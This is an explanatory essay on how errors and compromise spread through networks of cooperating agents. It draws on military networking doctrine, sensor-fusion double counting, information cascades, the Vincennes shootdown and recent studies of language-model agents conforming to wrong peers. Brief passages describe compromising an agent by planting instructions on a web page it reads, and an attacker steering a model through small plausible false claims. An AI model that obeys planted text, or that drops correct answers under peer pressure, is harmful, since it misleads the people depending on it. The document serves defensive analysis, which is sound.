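# Shared situational awareness among AI agents and the spread of error and compromise

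## The military case for sharing information, and its application to AI agents

Network-centric warfare, a military doctrine set out in the United States in the late 1990s, holds that a force becomes more effective when a network connects its parts and lets them share what they know. Its central idea is shared situational awareness, a common understanding among several people or machines of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Designers of AI systems now build groups of cooperating agents on much the same principle. An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text), that takes in information, decides and acts. Agents that share information can do things that none could do alone, but they can also spread mistakes to one another, and an outsider who gains control of one agent can use it to reach the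 others. The military literature is a useful place to start on that problem because it includes arguments for networking, measurements of the benefits, and critics' concerns about the drawbacks.

### The doctrine and its chain of claims

*Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999), the doctrine's primary text, describes a force as a set of linked nodes, some of which sense, some decide and some act. In the older "platform-centric" arrangement, a weapon depends on its own sensors. For example, the commander of a Hawk anti-aircraft battery has a radar that nobody else can use and missiles that nobody else can assign. Once the battery joins a network, a commander elsewhere can use its radar or send its missiles against a target that another unit has found.

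The military case for sharing information has four steps, which Nextgov's *Network warfare making progress* (2001) listed when the Pentagon reported to Congress on the subject. A robustly networked force shares information better. Sharing improves the quality of the information and the shared awareness of the situation. Shared awareness lets units synchronise themselves and speeds up command. Together these make the mission more effective.

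The second step has a solid physical basis, at least for radar. A single radar measures distance better than direction, so it can only place an aircraft somewhere inside a stretched-out region. A second radar elsewhere gives another region, and the aircraft should be where the two overlap. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability merges measurements from ships and aircraft this way, producing tracks good enough for one ship to fire at a target that only another ship's radar has seen.

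Self-synchronisation, in the third step, means coordination without orders from above. Alberts and colleagues listed its components as two or more networked units, shared awareness, and a set of rules about what to do in a given situation. In one of their examples, F-18s transmit their fuel and remaining weapons to an aircraft carrier while still in the air, so the deck crew can bring up the right ordnance early and controllers can reorder the landing queue. The process is fast because the data trigger the action without anyone having to make a request, but a wrong fuel figure would trigger it just as quickly.

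### What the fighter pilots gained

The best-known evidence comes from air combat. Alberts and colleagues cited an Air Force experiment in which F-15C fighters with data links more than doubled their kill ratio, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each one lost. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, examined what appears to be the same trial in its *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). Pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties of mock combat in the mid-1990s, in engagements ranging from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen. A radar aircraft always guided the home side. The main variable was whether the home fighters had only voice radio or also had Link 16, a digital data link. The link raised the kill ratio from 3.10 to 8.11 by day and from 3.62 to 9.40 by night, a factor of about 2.6 in both cases.

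British crews had a similar experience. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the best Royal Air Force pilots had never managed more than a draw against F-15Cs. With Link 16 and new tactics, they beat F-15Cs that had only voice communication by about four to one.

The link helped because it shares information much faster than a voice channel, where only one person can speak at a time. A controller can describe about three aircraft every ten seconds, and by then the first description is going out of date. Link 16 divides each second into 128 slots, each able to carry one aircraft's precise track, and everyone on the network receives every transmission. Pilots told RAND that they spent much less effort building a map in their heads. Wingmen, who had spent most of the fight gathering information and guarding their leader, were free to attack.

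A gain this large is unlikely to be luck, but it supports only part of the doctrine. The evidence that better information improved pilots' awareness, and that better awareness improved their decisions, comes largely from what pilots said afterwards, and formal interviews covered only two of them. RAND had no measurements of how pilots came to understand the situation during a fight.

Two other limits of the trial matter more here. With voice alone, all four fighters in a typical flight already heard the radar aircraft on one channel and each other on a second. Link 16 made this sharing faster, fuller and more exact but barely changed who was linked to whom, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a force should have many links or few. The trial also compared two ways of sharing mostly true reports, and RAND's later scoring left out the special harm of false ones. An aircraft's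 identification scored one if it was correct and zero if it was wrong or unknown. A pilot who mistook a friend for an enemy therefore scored the same as a pilot with no identification, though only the first was likely to shoot down a friend.

### The 5% example, run in both directions

Alberts and colleagues illustrated the value of sharing with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a planner needs one particular fact, and each organisation has a 5% chance of holding it. A planner who can consult only one source succeeds 5% of the time. With *n* independent sources, the chance that at least one of them holds the fact is

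1 − 0.95ⁿ

which comes to about 23% for five sources, 40% for ten and 72% for twenty-five. A network turns an unlikely event into a likely one.

If each source instead has a 5% chance of carrying a false report, the chance that at least one reaches the planner is again 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is the same 40% with ten sources. Adding sources therefore raises the chance of receiving a false report as much as it raises the chance of receiving a useful one.

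The symmetry ends once the report has arrived, because the gain requires the planner to recognise the right report as the one that matters, while the harm requires the planner to believe the wrong one. If *r* is the chance of recognising a true report, the chance of the gain is 1 − (1 − 0.05*r*)ⁿ. The chance of the harm is 1 − (1 − 0.05*a*)ⁿ, where *a* is the adoption probability, the chance that an agent shown a false claim accepts it and acts on it or repeats it. The table assumes a fairly discerning planner, who recognises 90% of true reports and accepts 20% of false ones.

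| Sources | At least one such report arrives | A true report arrives and the planner recognises it | A false report arrives and the planner accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 10% |
| 25 | 72% | 68% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 63% |

With ten sources, the network's benefits seem to outweigh its harms. With a hundred, the planner has almost nothing left to gain from adding more and has more likely than not accepted at least one falsehood. Good judgement slows the growth of the harm, but as long as *a* is above zero, the planner will eventually accept a falsehood if the number of sources keeps growing.

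In this example, the obvious remedy of believing only what at least two sources report would cut the planner's chance of getting the fact from 40% to under 9%. The fact is rare, so in nearly four out of five cases where it arrives, only one of the ten sources reports it. Corroboration works badly when the network's purpose is to find the one party who knows, and much better when many sources observe the same thing, as several radars observe one aircraft. Much of the later argument about redundancy depends on which of these two situations a group of agents is in.

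The arithmetic also assumes that the sources are independent, but they aren't if five of them read the same bulletin. And it covers only the reports that reach the planner. If the planner believes a false report and passes it on, the planner becomes a source for everyone else, and the 5% figure no longer describes what they receive.

### Cautions and critics

Alberts and colleagues were more cautious about the doctrine than its slogans suggest. They relied on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's potential value grows roughly with the square of its size, since each of *N* nodes can start an exchange with *N* − 1 others. But they stressed that these gains were only potential, and that connecting things across the battlefield without changing organisation and training would not guarantee better performance and might well make it worse. They saw no intrinsic value in tightly coupled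 links, and they rejected the idea that every node should have a direct link to every other. They wrote that "nobody knows" whether networking would make a force more or less vulnerable, and they wanted planners to test their designs against information attacks.

They did think that even poor information was worth sharing, because a common understanding of what is known and unknown is better than units operating in "isolated ignorance". That seems right if the shared picture shows its gaps, but much less clearly so if it presents guesses and observations in the same way.

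Critics thought the doctrine's supporters were not cautious enough. Milan Vego, a scholar of operational warfare, complained that the doctrine was becoming an orthodoxy that hardly mentioned the enemy and whose disadvantages nobody discussed in public. *Risks and Vulnerabilities of Network-Centric Forces* (Scherrer, 2003) starts from that complaint. Scherrer, then an Air Force major at the Naval War College, also drew on Thomas Barnett's article "The Seven Deadly Sins of Network Centric Warfare" (1999) to question self-synchronisation, arguing that units in the middle of a fight may not be able to keep track of the wider campaign, however good their screens are.

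Scherrer's more lasting warning was that a network's shape can make it vulnerable to attack. Networks that grow freely tend to develop a few very well-connected hubs. These networks survive random breakdowns well, but an enemy can bring them down by targeting the hubs. An attacker can also exploit automatic rerouting by disabling one node so that its traffic overloads the next, and the failure cascades. Scherrer recommended sturdier hubs, spare routes, and designs with fewer hubs.

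The sociologist Charles Perrow described the general form of this worry in *Normal Accidents* (1984), before the doctrine existed. Perrow argued that small failures will sometimes combine into disasters when the parts of a system interact in unforeseen ways and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Network-centric warfare deliberately increases the interactions and shortens the time between events. Alberts and colleagues knew a version of the objection, that a very fast force might end up reacting to its own moves and "chasing our tails". They replied that a network makes speed possible without making it compulsory, which is true for a commander who can choose to wait but less true for a rule that fires whenever the data change.

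Most of these critics were concerned with networks that stop working. The Department of Defense's report to Congress, *Network Centric Warfare* (2001), likewise conceded a risk of "a major loss of capability" if someone penetrated or seriously disrupted the networks. The danger of a network that works perfectly but carries false information gets less attention in this literature. Silbaugh (2005) came closest to it in *Network-centric Operations*, noting that even the doctrine's advocates accepted that closer synchronisation increases sensitivity to errors in both information and execution. Wells (2003), in *Managing the Double Edged Sword of Network Centric Warfare*, considered excessive access to information one of the main weaknesses of the systems then under development. Wells was thinking chiefly of overload and meddling by senior officers, but each additional reader of a report can also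 be misled by it.

### From linked forces to linked agents

The doctrine included machines from the beginning. Alberts and colleagues expected automated processes such as expert systems and trained neural networks, which they called "battlespace agents", to task sensors, turn a commander's intent into instructions, and find and resolve inconsistencies in the common operational picture, the shared display of who is where. An agent that resolves inconsistencies has power, because it decides which of two conflicting reports everyone else will see.

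Today's cooperating agents do mostly civilian work, so the example here is six agents that run deliveries for a relief charity. One reads weather forecasts, one reads road reports, one tracks stock, one plans routes, one books drivers, and one writes updates for the charity's staff. Together they maintain a shared picture, a common record that each uses to understand the situation. They can maintain it in three ways, and a false claim has different effects in each.

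Agents can share information by sending messages. For example, the road agent sends the route planner a message that the north bridge has closed, and the planner forwards it to the booking agent. Each recipient has its own copy, so a correction has to reach all of them.

AI agents can write notes to a common memory and search it when they need background for a task. A false note may do no harm for a week and then appear in the work of an agent that had no part in the original exchange.

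Alternatively, the agents can use a common database with one current entry for each fact. A single false entry changes what all six agents read at once, and so does a single correction, although the correction does not undo what the agents did in the meantime.

Each F-15 had its own radar, so its pilot could compare data from the link with what the aircraft detected. The route planner, by contrast, cannot observe the bridge. Unless its designers give it a camera feed or a second road service to consult, it has only other parties' text to rely on. The pilots' success with shared data is therefore weaker evidence for sharing among agents like these than among agents that can make their own observations.

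Agents can also share a picture that is wrong. If all six agents think the bridge has closed, they have a high degree of shared awareness even if it is still open.

### Error and compromise

A false claim can be an error or the result of a compromise. An error is a false claim by an agent that nobody intended, as when the road agent reads last year's notice and reports a closure. An agent is compromised when an outsider turns its behaviour against its purpose, for example by planting text on a road-information page that causes the road agent to follow the outsider's instructions.

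The route planner may receive exactly the same message whether the road agent is mistaken or compromised. Correcting a mistaken claim may end the trouble, but a compromised agent can go on to produce further false claims, send different versions to different recipients, or report accurately for days until a lie would be more useful. Asking the road agent to check again is a reasonable way to catch an error but a poor way to catch a compromise. A second agent that reads a different source helps with both, unless the same outsider has compromised it too.

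### Who hears from whom

The pattern of links among agents is called a topology, and an agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to. Four simple topologies recur in the research. The table shows each one for the six delivery agents, with links that carry information both ways.

| Topology | Example with six agents | Links | Degree | Most steps between any two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
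| Chain | Weather, roads, stock, routes, bookings and updates, each in contact only with its neighbours in that order | 5 | 1 at the ends, 2 elsewhere | 5 |
| Ring | The same order, with the update writer also in contact with the weather agent | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Star | The route planner exchanges messages with the other five, which have no contact with each other | 5 | 5 for the planner, 1 for the rest | 2 |
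| Mesh | All six post to and read one group conversation | 15 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the road agent wrongly reports that the bridge is closed. In the chain, the report has to pass through the stock, routes and bookings agents before it reaches the update writer, and any of the three could stop it or garble it further. In the ring, it can travel both ways round and come back to the road agent in new words, looking like confirmation. In the star, the report reaches all four other agents if the planner accepts it and none of them if the planner rejects it. In the mesh, every agent hears the mistake at once, including any that could contradict it. The pattern alone doesn't determine which of these is safest. A dense pattern speeds up both the false report and the objection to it, and the balance between them depends on how the agents treat what they hear.

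A diagram of the messages between agents can mislead if it leaves out shared storage. If the agents in a chain all read and write one database, anything in that database can pass from any agent to any other, as in a mesh.

### The four steps of a cascade

In a cascade, each agent that accepts a false claim or falls under an outsider's control passes the error or compromise to others, until it affects much of the network. Four things must happen for a cascade to occur, so reliably preventing any one of them prevents the cascade.

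The first step is entry, when a false claim gets into the shared picture through an agent's own mistake, a bad outside source or a deliberate attack. The reversed 5% example illustrates this step and gives little hope of preventing it, because a group that consults enough sources will eventually let something false in.

Next, an agent has to accept the claim, that is, treat it as true. For an AI system, this means acting on the claim or repeating it, whether or not machines can have beliefs. A route planner that marks the closure "unconfirmed" and keeps the northern route open has received the claim but not accepted it.

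The third is onward transmission. If the planner accepts the closure but only produces a route for its own use, the only harm is a longer drive. If it tells the booking agent and the update writer, each may tell others. Researchers summarise the combined effect of acceptance and transmission as a reproduction number, the average number of other agents that one affected agent passes the error to early in the spread.

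Last, the agents have to fail to correct the error, or correct it too late. The stock agent may have a delivery receipt from the far side of the bridge, timed an hour after the supposed closure. The receipt helps only if the stock agent connects it with the claim, the other agents give it more weight than a closure that three of them are now repeating, and the correction reaches the booking agent before the drivers set off on the southern road.

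## How a shared picture becomes confident and wrong

A group of honest agents can agree on something false even when there is no attacker and every agent reasons well. One mistaken report is enough if the group counts it as more evidence than it is. Engineers who combine data from several sensors have studied this problem for decades.

### One report counted twice

Suppose the relief charity's route planner wants to know how far along the northern road a truck has got, and two observers each send an estimate. Engineers describe the reliability of an estimate by its variance, the average of its squared error, so a smaller variance means a more precise estimate. If each estimate has a variance of 4 square kilometres, a typical error is about 2 km. When the two errors are independent, the planner should average the estimates, and the variance *P* of the result follows from

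1/*P* = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

which gives *P* = 2. The variance halves because one observer's overestimate often offsets the other's underestimate.

Now suppose there was only one observer, whose estimate reached the planner once directly and once through the stock agent. Averaging the estimate with itself leaves its error unchanged, so the true variance is still 4, although the formula gives 2. Double counting doesn't make the planner's best guess worse, but it makes the planner too confident. With a variance of 2, the planner would expect the truck to be within about 2.8 km of the estimate 95% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the truck is actually that close 83% of the time. If the planner counts the same estimate ten times, the 95% range shrinks to 1.2 km either side, and the truck is inside it less than half the time.

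With yes-or-no claims, double counting can change the decision as well as the confidence. Suppose the planner puts the chance that the north bridge is closed at 10%, and a report of closure is four times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open. One report raises the planner's estimate to 31%. Counting that report twice raises it to 64%, and counting it three times raises it to 88%. A planner that would have kept the northern route after one report abandons it after counting the same report twice.

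Engineers call this "data incest". *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) defines it as the double counting of one agent's information by others who don't know the layout of the network, which makes them overconfident. An agent can also double count its own report. In an example in *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014), an agent's initial report comes back to it two steps later by two separate paths. The ring of six delivery agents allows this. A chain or a star has only one route between any two agents, so it mostly avoids the problem, as long as agents don't send a neighbour's report back to that neighbour. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) illustrates the same pattern in people with data from a psychology experiment.

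Two streams of measurements can also share errors even when no message travels in a loop. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), they may rely on the same map or the same starting assumptions, or one may already include the other.

### Combining reports of unknown origin

An agent that knows how strongly two errors are correlated can allow for it. Usually it doesn't know. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced a method for this situation in 1997, called covariance intersection. Given estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, the agent picks a weight *ω* between 0 and 1 and computes

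1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* (*ω* *x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*) *x*₂/*P*₂)

The ordinary formula adds the information in the two reports, while this one takes a weighted average of it. If both variances are 4, the combined variance is 4 whatever the weight, so the agent claims no gain in precision. The table compares the two methods when the planner averages two estimates of variance 4.

| How the two estimates are related | Variance the agent claims if it assumes independence | Variance it claims with covariance intersection | True variance |
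|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The same report twice | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Covariance intersection never overstates precision, but in the top row it loses half of the precision available. *State Estimation* (2026) describes covariance intersection's results as pessimistic because the method treats all the data as fully correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain.

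For a single quantity, covariance intersection keeps the better estimate and ignores the other. It is more useful for positions on a map, where two sources can be weak in different directions. If one radar has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. Assuming independence would give 0.9, but 1.8 is still far better than the 9 that each radar has alone in its weak direction. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) applies the method to drones that share the positions of obstacles at sea, with the weight chosen to minimize the remaining region of uncertainty.

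The method guarantees that an agent won't understate the variance of its estimate, provided that no incoming report understated its own, but the estimate can still be wrong. If the only observer misread a milestone, the planner will still put the truck in the wrong place, though with less confidence than if it had counted the misreading twice.

### When agents stop using their own evidence

Unlike sensors, which share measurements, people and AI agents often share only their conclusions. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can lead a whole group to a wrong conclusion even if everyone reasons correctly. Economists call the result an information cascade.

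In Banerjee's example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one and B has a 49% chance. Each person also has a private hint, all hints are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person has a hint for B but can infer that the first had a hint for A. The two hints cancel out, which leaves the slight general preference for A, so the second person goes to A too. The third person realises that the second would have chosen A with either hint, and so learns nothing from that choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone who follows. All one hundred eat at A, although their combined hints strongly favoured B.

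The model of Bikhchandani and colleagues makes it possible to say how often this goes wrong. Suppose each agent's private evidence is right 70% of the time, nobody starts with a preference, and an agent follows its own evidence whenever the choices before it leave the matter balanced. The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In either case, everyone afterwards does best to copy them. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the next two start afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

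0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

(The economists had undecided agents flip a coin, which raises the figure to about 25%.) If 25 such agents instead wrote down their own evidence before hearing from anyone else and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Adding more agents makes the vote more accurate but doesn't help when agents decide in sequence, because the later agents never reveal their evidence.

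Bikhchandani and colleagues also stressed that cascades are fragile. A thousand followers add nothing to the evidence of the two agents they copied, so one good piece of public information can reverse the whole group's choice, provided the followers know how little evidence they are relying on. An agent that mistakes a thousand copies for a thousand independent judgments is double counting again, and good evidence will barely change its belief. Agents can help by passing on their reasons. An agent told "the bridge is closed, according to a notice dated last March" can question whether the notice is still current, which it couldn't do if told only "avoid the bridge".

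### Whether fewer links would help

Hearing from others can mislead a group, so its members might do better to hear from fewer of them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman tested this idea in simulations published in 2007 and 2010. Each simulated scientist chooses between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Those who currently think the new treatment is better try it on some patients and share the results with their neighbours, and everyone who sees the results updates their beliefs. If everyone comes to prefer the old treatment at the same time, the group never tests the new one again and so never corrects its mistake.

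Zollman found that scientists arranged in a ring took longer to agree than scientists who all saw each other's results, but were more often right. In a fully connected group, an unlucky run of early results discourages everyone at once. In a ring, some members haven't seen those results yet and keep testing. Zollman compared this to the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

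In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied that the effect holds only when the problem is hard. When they varied the model's settings, sparse networks did better only with few scientists, small batches of data, and two nearly equally good treatments. Otherwise, dense networks were about as reliable and reached the answer faster.

The settings matter because they affect how often early results mislead. If the old treatment works half the time and the new one 51% of the time, the new one will succeed in fewer than five patients in about 35% of ten-patient trials. With ten thousand patients per trial, it will succeed in fewer than half of them in only about 2% of trials. Sparse links protect a group against misleading early results, so they help little when such results are rare.

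The effect also depends on the group's beliefs determining what evidence it collects next. This can happen with the delivery agents. Once they all think the north bridge has closed, they send no trucks that way, so no driver ever reports that it is open. If the agents kept receiving bridge reports regardless of what they believed, they would have much less reason to limit their links.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

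On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), reported that the ship's own data tapes showed the aircraft climbing all the way to 13,500 feet. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with small boats at the time, and its captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

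The belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with one operator and one device. The operator pointed a receiver for aircraft identification codes at the airliner as it took off, but the receiver did not follow the aircraft automatically and kept picking up signals from the airport. It showed a military code, probably from a plane on the ground, and the operator announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit. Someone else labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large display that the senior officers used. The label stayed there even though the military code never came back and the ship's main system only ever recorded a civilian one.

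In the last minute or so, another crew member repeatedly called out that the aircraft was losing height. Three others supported this, though Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was not clear they had reached the conclusion independently. The officer advising Rogers on air defence, whose own console would have shown the aircraft climbing, passed the reports on without checking them and later said there had been "no reason to doubt them".

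Fogarty and Rogers gave different explanations of why the crew thought the airliner was descending. Fogarty blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to see what one expects. Rogers blamed a mix-up over track numbers, the labels that ships on a shared data link give to each aircraft they detect. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) set out this second version, based largely on interviews with Rogers. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, the Sides, labelled it 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131, but did not alert the crew. Another ship then assigned 4474 to an American attack plane descending more than a hundred miles away. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed in the old number and read out the movements of the wrong aircraft.

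If this is right, the error came from a step meant to prevent double counting. Two ships had reported the same aircraft, and the computer correctly merged their reports into a single track, but people kept using a name that the computer had dropped.

The evidence for the mix-up is suggestive but incomplete. Fogarty concluded that no confusion of tracks had occurred on the data link, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But Rogers's version concerns the reuse of 4474, and the inquiry's own timeline gives it some support. About two minutes before the ship launched its missiles, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. Nobody has established whether anyone read that aircraft's details out to the captain. The operator who supposedly typed the number remains unidentified, and Rogers had an interest in an explanation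 that did not blame the crew's judgement. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) compares the explanations and leaves the question open, while *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written for the Navy's history office, presents the mix-up as fact.

Roberts recounts that Rogers also cited the Navy's medical team, who thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misread their displays in the same way. That would be very unlikely if they were working separately, but these five could hear one another, so the first mistaken call could have influenced the rest.

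The network between ships therefore contributed, at most, a reused number. The F-14 label arose aboard the Vincennes and spread through the ship's own voice circuit and display. The wider network failed to correct the mistake. The captain of the Sides could see the aircraft climbing and judged it to be an airliner, according to Cox, but didn't speak up, assuming that the more advanced cruiser had a better picture. Like the diners in Banerjee's example, the captain gave more weight to what others seemed to know than to good private evidence. The admiral who approved the decision to fire had no usable data link, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The admiral therefore could not check what the Vincennes reported, and the approval added a second authority without adding any evidence.

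### Patriot batteries in 2003

The lack of a good network mattered even more in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The battery was still waiting for its full communications equipment, so its crew had little access to the wider picture of the airspace. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot batteries had too little shared awareness with the rest of the air defences, and that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly. The mistake about the Tornado came from the battery's own system, not from the network, and nobody with better information was in a position to correct it in time.

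### Language models that read each other's text

A language model bases its output on its context, the text it is given, such as instructions, documents and messages. When several agents work together, much of that text comes from other agents. Each agent rewords what it passes on, so when a mistaken claim that a bridge is closed comes back to the road agent, it looks more like a separate report than an exactly repeated sensor reading would.

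Agents can't apply covariance intersection directly to ordinary text, because text comes without a variance. An equally cautious rule would count any number of matching messages as one report unless the agent knows they have different origins. To know that, the agent needs a record of where each claim came from.

The error can also become harder to remove as other work comes to depend on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, call this "consensus inertia". In their account, agents turn an early mistake into assumptions, code and standards for judging later work. A late correction then conflicts with a chain of mutually consistent results. If the delivery agents have already rerouted three trucks, moved stock to a southern depot and told the staff to expect delays, the message "the bridge is open" conflicts with all of these. An agent may also rely on the closure without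 mentioning it, so a search for the false sentence would miss some of the affected work.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect by intervening at different steps in a workflow and counting the "polluted rounds" that had built up by then. On average, 1.0 polluted rounds had built up before an intervention at step 2, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

These figures measure how much bad context had accumulated before the intervention, not how difficult it was to remove. Some increase is almost inevitable, since an uncorrected mistake has more time to spread through the record when the intervention comes later. The growth also did not speed up, as the count rose by 1.9 between steps 2 and 4 and by 1.0 between steps 4 and 6. The interventions targeted different roles, an architect at steps 2 and 6 and a quality-assurance engineer at step 4, so timing was not the only thing that changed.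 A direct test would give the same agent the same correction at each step and record how often the group recovered and how much work it had to redo.

The same paper offers some separate evidence that agents rarely drop a false claim on their own. Xie and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the spread of a planted error in four network layouts. In their preferred version of the model, an agent holding the claim had an estimated chance of at most 2.5% of abandoning it in a given round.

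## When one agent believes another

Agents rarely drop a false claim once they accept it, so it matters a great deal whether they accept it in the first place. When the road agent reports that the north bridge is closed, the route planner can accept the report, reject it or check it elsewhere. The reversed 5% example used a fixed adoption probability, *a*, but in experiments with language models this probability varies widely with the claim, the sender and the number of other agents who agree.

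### Two rules for accepting a claim

Suppose the planner has ten neighbours and *k* of them report that the bridge is closed. One possibility is that each has a separate chance of convincing the planner, which then accepts with probability

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

If *a* is 20%, one neighbour convinces the planner 20% of the time, three convince it 49% of the time, and all ten 89%. The alternative is threshold adoption, where the planner accepts a claim only when a set share of its neighbours hold it. If the threshold is one half, four neighbours holding the claim have no effect, and the planner accepts it once five do.

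Researchers call the spread simple contagion when each exposure has a separate chance of causing adoption, and complex contagion when an agent adopts only after its exposure reaches a threshold. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a general model with both as extremes. In it, each agent adds up its recent exposures and adopts once the total is high enough, which for some agents may take only one contact. The difference matters for network design because a link to an unaffected neighbour can protect an agent that follows a threshold.

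Counting neighbours helps to tell the rules apart. Under separate chances, each extra neighbour raises the chance of acceptance by less than the one before, since it matters only if all the others have failed. Under a threshold, extra neighbours have no effect until the threshold is reached. If the threshold is slightly blurred, the chance of acceptance follows an S-shaped curve as the number of neighbours grows.

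### How acceptance rises with the number of peers

Two studies found this S-shape. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, assigned a model a yes-or-no opinion on a topic such as green energy, told it what share of its ten peers had answered the opposite, and asked again. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini shifted when only a minority did.

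Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested when a small model would accept a claim it could not look up, a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. If the prompt described the model's peers as experts, it had an even chance of accepting a plausible forecast once three of ten peers endorsed it. If the prompt described them as unreliable, an even chance required 9.4 peers. However, the agent's standard instructions said that it tends to accept a claim if "enough trusted peers" do, which comes close to writing a threshold into the agent. When instructed to be credulous, the same model accepted the claim from a single peer, and when instructed to be sceptical, it never accepted it.

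Results differ on questions with right answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 models on general knowledge (MMLU), hard science (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). Each model answered alone, then again after reading what its peers had supposedly said. The table shows how often models swapped a right answer for the peers' wrong one, which researchers call conformity. The third column shows the rate expected with four peers if each independently had the same chance of causing a swap as a single peer.

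| Test | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers, if chances were separate | Four wrong peers, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11.2% | 38% | 22.8% |
| GPQA | 36.5% | 84% | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA | 42.5% | 89% | 71.0% |

One wrong peer already overturns many correct answers, and three more add less than they would if each had a separate chance of overturning an answer. This doesn't refute the rule of separate chances, because the figures are averages. If some answers are lucky guesses that any objection overturns and the rest are firm, the first peer overturns most of the guesses. Hussain and Nielbo's data suggest such a mixture, since four wrong peers overturned only 14.7% of the MMLU answers that had survived one wrong peer, but 73.4% of those that one wrong peer had overturned. A simple threshold fits no better. A rule based only on the share of peers who disagree would give one peer out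 of one the same effect as four out of four, since both are unanimous.

In Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani's *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), twelve models each saw answers from seven scripted peers, and the effect of adding correct peers depended on the model. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) conformed to the wrong answer 10.4% of the time when all seven peers were wrong, 11.5% when two were right and 2.9% when four were right. Their conformity fell only around the point where correct peers outnumbered wrong ones. In models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity fell with every correct peer, from 7.1% with none to 0.3% with four. When the researchers asked the smallest models to reason before answering, their conformity also fell gradually as correct peers were added.

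This difference may explain why findings about a lone dissenter conflict. Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct voice lowered conformity, but *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports a case in which a single dissenting opinion increased it. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, one correct peer made five models, each with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conform more, while the four largest models conformed slightly less.

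The data therefore don't establish which of the two rules is correct. Threshold adoption is the better fit for opinions and forecasts, and for some smaller models on factual questions, but a designer can't rely on it for protection because a single peer can overturn between 11% and 43% of right answers. The experiments are also limited as tests of the rules because they showed the model all its peers in one prompt, whereas working agents often receive a claim in separate messages over time. A better test would send the same claim one message at a time and record when the agent accepts it.

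### What makes a peer convincing

A model conforms most often when it is least able to answer correctly on its own. Across the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested, conformity on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%, and the more accurate models conformed less. Size made no difference within the tested range of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Soffer and colleagues, who included smaller models, concluded that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the questions.

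*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed to its peers. The models readily adopted a wrong answer close to what they would have said themselves but hardly ever a far-fetched one, and ten peers often swayed them no more than five did. The paper suggests that an attacker would do better with a series of small, plausible steps than with a large crowd. An attacker might first tell the route planner that the bridge has a weight limit, then that it is shut to trucks, and finally that it is closed.

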